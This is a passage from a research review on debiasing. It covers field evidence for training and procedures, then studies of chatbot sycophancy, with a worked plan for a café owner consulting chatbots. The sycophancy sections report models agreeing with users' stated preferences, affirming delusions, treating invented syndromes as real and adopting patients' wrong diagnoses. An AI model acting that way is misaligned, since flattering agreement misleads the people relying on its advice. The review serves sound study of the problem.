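Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained students, who had played the game an average of 18 days earlier. Among the trained students, 56.8% of those who had played within the previous 11 days chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played six or seven weeks before. The second group had only 57 students, so the gap could be chance or the effect wearing off.

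### Why 29% became 19%

The original abstract reports that trained students were 29% less likely than untrained students to choose the inferior option. On the publisher's website, the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* now gives 19%, with the rest of the wording unchanged. The abstract does not explain the correction, but anyone can check it against the percentages in the article:

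(72.2 − 58.8) / 72.2 = 0.186, or about 19%

The source of the 29% figure is unclear. It doesn't match the other usual ways of expressing the result, which are the absolute difference (13.4 percentage points) and the fall in the odds of racing (45%). An arithmetic or typing error seems most likely. The correction makes the effect sound a third smaller, but the data and statistical test are unchanged.

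The old figure still appears in the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, a news article about the study, and in Sellier and colleagues' own popular account from 2024. Korteling and colleagues use the correct figure but at one point mistake it for the share of students who showed transfer. Most of the trained students still chose to race, and if the training caused the whole difference, it changed the decision of about one student in seven.

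### Did the training cause the difference?

The researchers did not assign students to the two groups at random. Students chose their own sessions, and the keen or careful ones may have booked early. The trained group did score higher on a short test of whether people question intuitive answers, although the training itself could have raised those scores. The untrained group also included 22 students who booked a session but never turned up.

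Sellier and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. The effect remained when they controlled for grades, work experience and scores on the reflection test. It also remained when they compared only students who had played the game within a day of the case, before or after. Those students probably differed very little in how eagerly they had signed up, and 50.0% of the trained ones chose to race, compared with 85.7% of the untrained. This answers the objection well, but the comparison included only 50 students, and the true gap could plausibly have been from 6 to 54 percentage points. The researchers also had not registered their analysis in advance, so they were free to choose among comparisons like this one.

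What the students had learned is less clear. In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, against 2.07) but not significantly more arguments against it. This is almost the reverse of the consider-the-opposite technique. They also paid no more attention to temperature in their reasons, even though it was the reason to withdraw.

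The game may have made students more cautious without making them better at finding the pattern, since the cautious choice happened to be the right one in this case. The effect held up when the researchers checked for caution by controlling for students' confidence in their decision, but a person can feel sure about a risk and still decline to take it. Testing students on a second case, where the bold option was correct, would settle the question. This matters to the café owner because training that only made her more timid would steer her away from good plans as well as bad ones.

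### Why a course case is only partly a field setting

Sellier and colleagues call their study a field experiment, which is a fair description by the standards of this literature. The students were doing their normal coursework, did not know that anyone was measuring their bias, and worked on a problem that looked nothing like the training game.

But a student who got the case wrong risked nothing worse than a poor mark or an awkward class discussion. The case also supplied all the evidence the students needed in two graphs, while the café owner has to decide for herself what to look up. Business students also know that a case is a test of judgment and may suspect a trap, so receiving one is a kind of cue even if nobody mentions bias.

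The students also had no personal reason to hope that racing was the right answer. The case pushed them towards it, so it measured only the hypothesis-testing part of confirmation bias. Korteling and colleagues suspect that students may have learned a useful trick for this kind of problem without becoming less inclined to favour what they already believe. No one knows yet whether any training transfers to decisions in which people badly want one of the answers. The researchers themselves wrote in 2024 that their findings were limited to a single field experiment.

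### A semester of practice

A longer course might have a more lasting effect than an hour-long game. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared students in a critical-thinking class at an American university with students in other introductory philosophy classes (397 in total). The class taught five rules, such as not inferring causes from correlations alone and ignoring money already spent.

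The teaching method was a kind of precommitment. The teacher introduced each rule with a case so easy that almost everyone agreed with it. The case for opportunity costs was a person who opens one of three envelopes, finds $5 and keeps it without looking in the other two. Students then committed themselves to the rule, often in front of the class. For the rest of the semester, they met harder cases that tempted them to break the rule. When they broke it, the teacher reminded them of their commitment ("Isn't this like the 3 envelope problem?").

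The class reduced four of the five biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck due. Sixteen months after the class ended, the students still showed the benefit on questions they had not seen before. This was the longest follow-up of any study described here.

Students chose which class to take, and the researchers tested them with survey questions, so this would not count as transfer under Korteling's definition. Confirmation bias was not on the list, but the method would suit it well. For example, most people will readily agree that a coach who replays a match until his team wins has learned nothing about the team. Once the café owner agreed to that, she would find it harder to defend her fifth new chat.

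### Forecasters and intelligence analysts

The strongest evidence on whether debiasing lasts and transfers outside the laboratory comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored tournaments in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. One of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a training module that took less than an hour. The module covered habits such as asking how often similar things have happened before and reviewing past mistakes.

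Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock published the results in 2016. In each of the four years, trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones, as measured by the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. The forecasters made their predictions over the months after the training, on questions about real events that nobody could have rehearsed.

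This forecasting evidence meets more of the requirements for transfer than anything else in this literature, but the forecasters knew they were being scored, which constantly reminded them to be careful, and probably few of them had much at stake in the events. Accuracy also depends on more than bias, so the gain need not have come from reducing bias.

The intelligence agencies' own methods have done less well. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised analysis of competing hypotheses to counter confirmation bias. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, compares each with every piece of evidence in a grid, and looks for the one with the least evidence against it. Many people would recommend something similar to the café owner.

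In 2018 Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the technique on 50 intelligence analysts, using a task with a calculable right answer. Half had recently trained in the technique and used it on the task, while the rest used whatever approach they liked. The analysts using the technique were slightly less accurate. A later article by Dhami, Belton and Mandel found that trained analysts didn't follow all of its steps, and found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias.

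Mandel and colleagues then adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, and averaged them across analysts. This required nothing of the analysts and cut the average error by 61%.

### Doctors and fingerprint examiners

Doctors often settle on a diagnosis within minutes and then interpret later findings to fit it. In 2010 Mamede and colleagues published an experiment with 36 trainee doctors in the Netherlands. The trainees first assessed written cases, then diagnosed new ones, some of which looked like the earlier cases but had a different cause. The more experienced trainees tended to give the diagnosis they had recently seen. Their accuracy improved after they reviewed those cases using a set procedure, in which they listed the findings that supported their diagnosis, the findings that counted against it and the alternatives.

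Some of that gain may have come from taking a second look, and the trainees worked from paper. In 2019 O'Sullivan and Schofield tested a quicker version, a checklist called SLOW that included a prompt to consider what would follow if the opposite were true. Participants liked it, but it did not significantly improve their diagnoses.

Forensic science has gone furthest in controlling what people know when they make a judgment. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had partly reasoned backwards, identifying features in the smudged Madrid print after seeing them in Mayfield's. To prevent this, some laboratories now require the forensic equivalent of pre-registration, in which examiners record what they see in the crime-scene print before they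 look at the suspect's.

In a 2015 study, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 170 fingerprint examiners 22 pairs of prints each. The examiners marked the features of the first print in each pair before seeing the second. When they declared a match, they had gone back and added or removed features 90% of the time. Many of these changes were probably sensible, since a clear print can help an examiner read a blurred one. But in the study's only false match, the examiner had added almost all the matching features after seeing the second print.

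Every examiner in that study recorded a first reading, so we can't tell from it whether doing so prevents errors. The record was still useful, because without it the false match would have looked like any other. The café owner's dated note could be useful in the same way if she marks every later change in a different colour.

### The techniques ranked by field evidence

The ranking below orders techniques for improving judgment by how well each has worked on realistic tasks outside a psychology laboratory. Laboratory results only break ties.

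| Rank | Technique | Best evidence from realistic settings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting training | Randomised trials over four years; 6–11% more accurate on real events | Forecasters knew they were being scored and had little at stake |
| 2 | Registered Reports | 44% positive results in published psychology, against 96% in ordinary papers | Not randomised; publication whatever the result explains part of the gap |
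| 3 | Listing reasons against a figure | Car experts; a suggested price had two-thirds less influence | Someone prompted them on the spot; nobody tested whether they would do it alone |
| 4 | Game-based training | Racing case; 19% fewer students chose the worse option | One study, not randomised; caution may explain it |
| 5 | Critical-thinking class | Four biases still lower after 16 months | Not randomised; survey questions, not decisions |
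| 6 | Recording a reading before seeing the comparison | Exposed how a false fingerprint match arose | No evidence yet on error rates |
| 7 | Structured reflection in diagnosis | Trainee doctors corrected biased diagnoses | Written cases; a short checklist didn't help |
| 8 | Analysis of competing hypotheses | None in its favour; analysts slightly less accurate | Analysts skipped steps |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. A reader who cares most about lasting effects would put the critical-thinking class third, and one who insists on random assignment would put the game lower.

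Committing to criteria, the pre-mortem and commitment devices are not covered here because they have not really been tested in the field as defences against bias. Randomised field trials have tested commitment devices, but on habits such as smoking and saving, not on whether people's conclusions became fairer.

Nor does any study in the table show that a technique stops people from reaching a conclusion they want in their private lives.

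### Changing the procedure or changing the person

Many researchers have concluded that it is better to change how people make a decision than to change the people, and two findings support this view. Advisers in Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiment gave more honest advice, without any training, when they saw the evidence before learning about the commission. Averaging the analysts' answers improved accuracy far more than teaching them a technique.

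However, the table doesn't support the lesson as it stands. Training ranks first, fourth and fifth, and the lowest-ranked technique is a procedure. Simple registration is also a procedure, and scientists routinely depart from their plans without saying so.

The procedures with good results also gave control of at least one step to someone other than the person who might be biased. Mandel and colleagues did the averaging themselves. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia controlled the order of the information in their experiment. A journal accepts a Registered Report before anyone knows the study's results. Analysis of competing hypotheses, by contrast, leaves every step to the analyst, who can skip the tedious ones. The analyst also has to judge how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, and recording those judgements in a grid does not stop them from being biased.

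The better debiasing procedures work only where someone has set them up. A fingerprint examiner whose lab keeps her from seeing the suspect's print too early has no such protection when she is deciding whether to buy a house. Training is weaker, but she can use it for both decisions.

This is a problem for the café owner, because nobody runs her decision for her. If she both designs the procedure and carries it out, she is using the version with the poor record. She can improve on it by giving one step to someone else. For example, a friend could look up the rents of cafés that survived and cafés that closed, and give her both lists before she tells him about the shop by the station.

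## Rules and instructions users can set before they ask

Before she opens a chatbot, the café owner can decide on her own how to word her question, what instructions to give the model, and what to write down. Researchers have tested wording and instructions, but they have usually scored the chatbot's replies and rarely checked whether a better reply leaves the reader with a better-founded belief. None of the studies described here tested a complete written plan.

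### Asking instead of telling

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether phrasing alone can make a chatbot more agreeable. They began with 40 yes-or-no questions that reasonable people disagree about, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). Some versions denied the claim, and some attributed the view to "the user" instead of "I", for a total of 11 wordings per question.

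GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every wording ten times. Two AI graders scored each reply from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to questions scored close to zero, 24 percentage points lower on this scale than replies to the other wordings. Among those other wordings, plain statements led to the least sycophancy and convictions led to the most.

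Part of this gap comes from how sycophancy was measured. The graders looked for agreement with the user's view, and someone who only asks a question hasn't expressed one. A chatbot could make the same one-sided case in reply to a question and to a stated conviction, and only the second reply would look sycophantic. Scores were also low overall, with a median of 1, and two of the three models tested served as graders. The questions had no correct answers, so the study couldn't test whether asking instead of telling produced more accurate advice.

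Dubois and colleagues also tested ways to reduce sycophancy when users word their messages as statements. One instruction told the model to restate the message as a question before answering, and another told it to answer "without being sycophantic". The first reduced sycophancy about one and a half times as much as the second, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The reduction was 2.7 times as large when a separate model restated the message and passed on only the question.

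The café owner can rephrase her belief as a question herself, changing "I'm convinced this street can support another café" to "Can this street support another café?" Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less than the plain instruction. Presenting the plan as a stranger's might work better, since "the user" is still the person asking, but Dubois and colleagues did not test that.

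### Neutral questions can still lean

Phrasing a prompt as a question is not enough to get an impartial answer if the user has already revealed her preference. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 decisions to 106 models, some released only weeks before. Half were matters of taste, such as naming a cat, and half were weightier, such as choosing between job offers. Each decision had two defensible options, and Parikh asked about both so that a model's own preference between them would cancel out. The models could answer only yes or no.

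When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Many recent models were less likely to agree when the user asked "Luna is the better choice, right?", but other hints did not have the same effect. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user added "right?" and 14 points more often with "maybe?".

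This seems to conflict with Dubois and colleagues' finding that users who are more certain get more sycophantic replies. But their study scored whole paragraphs for flattery and agreement, while Parikh counted "yes" answers. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can also mean "Might Luna be better?", to which "yes" is a fair answer whichever name is used. Both studies suggest that the café owner should leave her preference out altogether.

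Even questions that reveal no preference can produce very different answers:

| Neutral question about naming a cat | Average share of "yes" replies |
|---|---|
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% |
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% |
| I'm deciding between Luna and Willow. Is Luna the better choice? | 31% |

Parikh asked about each option in turn, so a 71% yes rate means models would approve both options at least 42% of the time (71 + 71 − 100). If the café owner asks "Should I open the café?" and gets a yes, she might also have got a yes to "Should I keep my job?" Naming both options makes the comparison explicit. It also led many models to answer no to both, which may have been a way to avoid choosing. In an ordinary chat, a model could explain that both options were reasonable.

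### Telling the chatbot not to agree

Users can also tell many chatbots how to behave in all later conversations by saving a standing instruction. Several tests suggest that a single sentence can change replies a great deal.

Medical Economics (2025) describes a test in which researchers slipped invented syndromes and laboratory tests into clinical cases. GPT-4o treated the inventions as real 53% of the time, and a one-line caution reduced this to 23%. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about agreeable AI, reports a Georgia Tech simulation from October 2026 in which a chatbot gave 73.8% fewer replies affirming a user's delusions after researchers told it not to simply agree. Depending on how common such replies were to begin with, that could mean a fall from 40 replies in 100 to about 10, or from four to one.

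Invented syndromes and delusions are easier for a chatbot to handle than a business plan, because the right response is to reject them. A chatbot told not to agree with the café owner could obey by raising weak objections even if the plan is good.

The follow-up question Hills recommends, "Could you be wrong?", has a similar problem. In one of his demonstrations, ChatGPT had to pair each word on a list with either John or Sara. It gave "office" and "salary" to John and "home" and "children" to Sara. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it acknowledged that it had followed gender stereotypes. In another, it answered a question about a disease of a nonexistent organ and didn't point out that the disease seemed to be fictional until Hills asked the follow-up. Hills ran each example more than ten times and got consistent results.

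But he chose examples in which the first answer was flawed or incomplete. We would also need to see what happens when the question follows a sound answer to know whether it separates good answers from bad ones. A chatbot that always replies "Yes, I could be wrong" gives the café owner an easy way to dismiss bad news. If she uses the question, she should ask it after every reply, including the ones she likes.

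An instruction given in the middle of a chat may not last. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), simulated users made delusional claims over many turns. When told at the fourth turn to be honest, the models pushed back, but they returned to affirming the claims within a few turns. They criticised the same claims correctly when given each claim on its own. Luthra suggests, but did not test, that a model's earlier agreement influences what it writes next. The experiments were small, and most used one model, but they are a reason to give instructions at the start and put important questions in a fresh chat.

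### Patients who had already diagnosed themselves

Instructions had much less effect in a test where the user held firmly to a wrong answer. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang had an AI model play patients from 1,273 US medical licensing exam cases. Some described their condition in a balanced way, while others had settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis and emphasised whatever fitted it. After three rounds of conversation, the model acting as the doctor chose one of four possible answers.

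The slanted accounts lowered the six models' accuracy by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 64% to 25%, the same as guessing. When it was wrong, it chose the patient's own diagnosis 81% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

The simulated patients still mentioned the facts that counted against their preferred diagnosis, but gave them less emphasis. The café owner could likewise tell the chatbot about the two failed shops and still get a poor answer if she plays them down. The experiment measured something close to a worst case, though, because the patients' preferred diagnosis was always wrong, while real people's hunches are sometimes right.

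Zuo and colleagues tried three instructions to correct the problem:

| Instruction to the model | Models it helped | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consider all relevant medical aspects | 6 of 6 | +4.2 points |
| Look for bias in the patient's account | 4 of 6 | +1.2 points |
| Separate objective from subjective information first | 2 of 6 | −2.3 points |

The slanted accounts had lowered the models' scores by 20 points on average, so even the best instruction recovered only about a fifth of the loss. Asking the model to take a wide view worked better than asking it to detect bias, perhaps because a slanted account of real symptoms looks much like an ordinary one.

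Using a stronger model helped far more. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, got 87% of cases right with even-handed patients and 85% with biased ones. But it got only 64% to 76% right when judging transcripts of biased consultations conducted by the other models. Some of the patients' bias seems to have carried over through the transcripts. The café owner should therefore give a second model her original facts instead of pasting in her earlier conversation.

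All these models are now old. Current ones may resist a slanted account better, but Parikh's results show that they are still sensitive to a stated preference.

### Whether a better reply changes the user's mind

An instruction protects the café owner only if the improved reply also improves her judgment. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that this can happen. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Chatbots arguing for the theory substantially increased belief in it, but telling the chatbot to give only accurate information greatly reduced that effect.

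In these experiments, the researchers wrote the instruction and participants could not remove it. The instruction also restrained a chatbot that had been told to persuade people of something dubious. A typical chatbot is not told to do this, and a user can mislead herself with accurate facts if she asks only for the favourable ones.

*Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, found that neither working with an AI system nor getting guidance on how to prompt it significantly reduced people's tendency to favour information that matched their beliefs. This bias persisted even though the AI system was better than groups of people at identifying credible information. A preliminary study could easily miss a modest benefit, but Leung and Urminsky also had little success with prompts asking people to correct their own searches.

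Knowing about sycophancy may help somewhat. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a simulation in which even ideally rational users could spiral into delusion with a flattering chatbot. Making users aware of the flattery reduced the risk without eliminating it. However, the users were mathematical models of ideal rationality, so the simulation didn't cover people who want a particular answer.

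We can therefore be fairly confident that a user can change a chatbot's replies by setting instructions in advance, but much less confident that she can change her own beliefs this way. She can still give most weight to the half of a balanced reply that she likes. The café owner's plan has to cover how she will use the replies as well as how she will get them.

### A one-page plan for the café

The plan below is an example with invented business figures. She would write and date it before asking any chatbot about the café, and attach a fact sheet with the rent, her savings, the expected costs and the history of the two closed shops.

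| Part of the plan | What she writes | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Here are the facts about a proposed café. Which is more likely: that within 12 months it covers rent, wages and £2,000 a month for its owner, or that it doesn't? Which three facts would most change your answer?" | Parikh found that stating a preference raised agreement and naming both options lowered it. He tested only yes-or-no questions. |
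| Instruction | "Consider all relevant aspects before answering." I will paste this into each chat. | It helped all six of Zuo and colleagues' models, but only a little. |
| Current probability | "50% that it will cover them." | None showing that this helps. In the pea experiment, people who recorded a first estimate made less use of good advice. |
| Weighted criteria | "At least 1,800 passers-by on an average weekday: 40 points. Rent below 15% of forecast takings: 30. The earlier shops closed for reasons that wouldn't affect mine: 20. No other café within five minutes' walk: 10. Below 70 points, I stay in my job." | Ranking research methods before seeing the results removed the influence of prior beliefs in Ebersole's child-care study. There is no finding behind the weights. |
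| What would lower the probability | "Two replies out of three against the café take me to 43%, and three take me to 22%. Below 50%, I stay in my job." | Lilley and Wheaton's participants mostly responded to facts as they had said they would, on the exact question they had answered. |
| Chats and models | "One fresh chat with each of three companies' models, all on Saturday, with memory off." | Stopping at the first yes makes a yes worth little. Fresh chats avoid the build-up of agreement that Luthra found. |
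| Conflicting replies | "Two out of three in favour take me to 57%, and three take me to 78%. I will check any fact the replies disagree about." | None from experiments. The figures come from Bayes' rule. |
| Exceptions | "I may add a chat only for a new fact that my friend can check, and not before the next day." | None for chatbots. The delay comes from the phone app that let people change their limits only from the next day. |
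| Who sees the record | "My friend gets this page before the first chat and all the transcripts afterwards, and she counts the votes." | In studies Kunda reviewed, people were less biased if they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their judgments. Nobody in them used a chatbot. |

The probabilities assume, as before, that a chatbot is right about 70% of plans, good or bad, and that the correlation between replies is 0.5. All three replies would then be right about 54% of the time and wrong about 15% of the time, so a unanimous yes means the plan has a 54/(54 + 15), or 78%, chance of being good. Two would be right and one wrong 18% of the time, and one right and two wrong 14% of the time, so a two-to-one vote in favour means only a 57% chance. Her friend should start from the same figures, because they were chosen before anyone knew how the vote would go.

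She turns memory off because stored information about a user can make a model more agreeable, according to MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. The criteria use facts she doesn't yet have. A low count of passers-by can stop the plan by itself, because the other criteria total only 60 points. In a real plan, the thresholds should come from someone who has run a café and hasn't seen her figures.

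She should collect those facts even if she gets three favourable replies from the chatbots, because the replies don't show how many people walk past the shop on a Tuesday.

The programming students' AI contract is the closest thing to a test of a plan like this, but it dealt with overreliance, not bias. Parts of the café owner's plan might also work against each other. For example, sharing the page could help her keep to the criteria but also make her reluctant to abandon her stated probability.

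### Ways around the plan

The café owner can undermine the plan before her first chat by choosing a convenient starting estimate. If she writes 80% instead of 50%, three replies against the café lower it only to 53% by the same arithmetic, so nothing the chatbots say could lead her to stay in her job. Her friend can catch this by asking, before the chats begin, which replies would make her drop the café.

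She can also edit the question or the instruction. Changing "Is opening the café the better choice?" to "Should I open the café?" seems minor, but the equivalent change raised the share of yes answers from Parikh's models from 48% to 71%. She might also soften an instruction to be critical because the replies had become unpleasant. Lee describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating, challenging or standard chatbot. People who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies, but those who used the validating one enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to return. The standard chatbot had similar effects to the validating one.

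The plan requires her to paste the instruction into each chat, which at least leaves a record of any change. A saved standing instruction is more convenient, but a transcript may not show the instruction's wording at the time. She could keep a dated copy and have her friend compare it with the transcripts.

Fresh chats are harder to police because the plan depends on them. They stop earlier agreement from shaping the next reply, but each one is also another chance to get a yes. The café owner can open a fourth on her phone and never mention it, or run several "just to test the wording" before she dates the page. The simplest remedy is for her friend to run the three chats from the fact sheet and send back every reply. She could still consult another chatbot afterwards, but she would find it harder to tell herself that it was part of the plan.

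The plan limits how often she asks whether the café will succeed, but she could still spend weeks asking about menus, paint colours and a resignation letter. The chatbot may answer these questions as though she has already decided, which would make the café feel more settled even though no one has assessed it. She could postpone such questions until she has scored the criteria.

The hardest evasion to recognise is asking the chatbot to approve an exception. Suppose two of the three replies are against the café, and she writes, "I think they underestimated the summer trade. Would it be reasonable to ask once more with better figures?" The request sounds responsible, but it also reveals what she wants. If the chatbot agrees, she has the respectable justification that Kunda thought motivated reasoners need for breaking the rule that was meant to restrain her.

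Chatbots can be firm about plain facts. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which users repeated false statements, such as that a square has five sides, throughout a conversation. Seven models affirmed the statements in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. But whether one more chat would be reasonable is a matter of judgment, so a chatbot could endorse it without saying anything false.

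For this reason, the plan lets her friend decide on exceptions, but only after seeing a new fact. Last year's monthly takings from a café on the same street would count, but "The summer trade will be better than they think" wouldn't. The friend should apply the same test if the replies favour the café and bad news arrives later, since allowing only exceptions that help the café would bring the bias back.

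## Commitments built into AI interfaces

The café owner's plan relies on a friend to run the chats and decide on exceptions. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice won't recruit anyone to do this. The company behind the chatbot could do part of the job by giving broader answers to slanted questions, asking users for their own judgment first, or making them wait. Broader answers have had the most encouraging results so far, while one forced wait seems to have done more harm than good.

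### Broader answers to narrow questions

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tried both helping users correct for slanted questions and building tools that make the correction for them. Their 21 studies had 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people wrote the search term they would use to learn about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms favoured one side. People tended to favour the side they already believed, though the correlations were weak.

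Few people seem to do this on purpose. Another 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Their search terms again leaned towards their existing beliefs, but only 8% said they were looking for confirmation.

A slanted search can also change what people do. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then choose an energy drink to take home. Among those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

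The table shows what happened when the researchers tried to counter the slant. Higher scores mean a more favourable view of caffeine, or of how thinking ability changes with age.

| What the researchers changed | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asked users to search a second time | 130 | Final beliefs depended on starting beliefs at least as much as after one search |
| Asked users, before an assigned search, how the opposite search might have changed their view | 431 | Gap between "benefits" and "risks" searchers was 0.87 points instead of 1.67 |
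| Search engine showed results on both benefits and risks | 333 | Views fell between those of people shown only benefits and only risks |
| Search engine showed both sides on age and thinking | 770 | Average belief was 3.88 instead of 3.28 |
| Search engine mixed broader results with the user's own | 193 | Average belief was 4.72 instead of 4.22 |
| Chatbot had instructions to give a balanced answer | 793 | Average belief was 3.98 instead of 3.40 |

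Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the tool works better than prompting the user. Their prompt, a version of consider-the-opposite, still cut the effect of a slanted search by about half, which is a good result for one question. No single study compared a prompt with a redesigned tool, so the ranking is uncertain.

The studies of redesigned tools also measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. A chatbot that praised older minds to everyone would have raised the average too. Another study, with 751 people, came closer to measuring bias. Some used their own search terms, and the rest all searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". The broad search slightly reduced the influence of starting beliefs. A one-point difference in starting belief went with a 0.55-point difference afterwards, compared with 0.64 points among people who used their own terms.

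Users rated the broader answers as no less useful or relevant than the narrow ones, so a company could offer them without annoying its customers. The chatbot needed only a simple instruction to give a balanced answer with pros, cons and several perspectives, in up to 250 words. The café owner could save much the same text as a standing instruction, but she could also delete it after one discouraging reply. The participants couldn't do that, and didn't know the instruction existed.

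Leung and Urminsky expect broader answers to do less on topics where people resist changing their minds, which may well include the café.

### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing is an interface design that makes users think or answer before the AI's advice appears. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI tools in *To Trust or to Think* because people often followed an AI's wrong suggestions, and explaining the suggestions hadn't solved the problem.

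They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. Some participants had no AI, and others saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to choose an answer first and could then revise it.
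- They had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

Together, the forcing designs reduced but didn't eliminate reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing an explanation straight away. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

Later results vary. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

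The question users must answer can also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people used AI for writing tasks. Some had to answer short questions about the AI's plan before they could review its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to their mental effort. Asking what would happen if a key step changed was less effective, and combining the two may have been worse than asking about assumptions alone. Yet users thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so their impressions were a poor guide to which design to choose.

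All these designs target people who accept wrong advice too easily. The café owner may accept a yes too easily but also resist a no too strongly. A design that made her more sceptical of all advice would help her question a yes, but it would also make her resist a no even more.

### When people have already judged the case

In Falk and Zimmermann's pea experiment, people who had recorded a first estimate made less use of good advice. A chatbot that asks users for their own answer first could have the same effect. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much good advice users might reject. It analyses ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. When people had judged a case wrongly and the AI correctly disagreed, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time.

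Berger and colleagues compared this with the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers simulated the procedure by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI help. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person agreed with the AI in 71% of cases.

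The second person had no earlier answer to defend, but was less likely to reject the AI's mistakes. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, while people who received the advice themselves kept their correct answer 80% of the time. The table applies these rates to 100 typical cases, leaving out those in which the first person and the AI agreed.

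| Type of disagreement | Cases | Right if the first person decides after seeing the advice | Right if a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

The second person gets about 3.5 more cases right per hundred. Berger and colleagues' own statistical model of all ten datasets puts the gain at about 4.5. At these rates, the procedure helps as long as the AI is right in at least 47% of disagreements.

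A chatbot that endorses most plans will often pass that test because, as in the earlier example, its rejections are more reliable than its endorsements. The café owner would be resisting the replies that deserve the most weight.

These figures don't prove that answering first makes people stubborn. In four of the ten datasets, people who saw the AI's advice had never recorded their own answer, so the researchers estimated how often they changed their minds by comparing them with people who had no AI. People may also ignore good advice because they can't tell it from bad advice. But the results fit the pea experiment, and they suggest that a design that protects people from an AI's mistakes can also stop them from correcting their own mistakes.

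The café owner cannot fully copy the procedure on her own because it needs a second person, and any fresh look she takes at the plan will start from the view she already holds. A close friend who has heard about the café for months may share her blind spots. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the procedure can't beat both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people when the two people and the AI make nearly identical judgments. A second chatbot is a weak substitute for a second person, since different models often make the same mistakes.

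The second person also has to be good at the task. People did 1 to 3 percentage points worse with a tiebreaker from the weakest third than if they had received the AI's advice themselves, and 6 to 17 points better with one from the strongest third.

She could get closest by giving her fact sheet to someone who runs a café in another town and doesn't know which answer she wants. That person would have to give a verdict before seeing any chatbot's reply, and she would have to agree beforehand to accept it if she and the chatbot disagree. She may find agreeing to this the hardest step because it means giving up the final decision.

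### Waiting and the order of information

Teachers often worry that students will ask an AI tutor for help before trying to understand the material. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested whether a forced delay would help. They gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test that paid them for correct answers. One group had only the text, another could use an AI tutor throughout, and a third had to read for ten minutes before they could use it.

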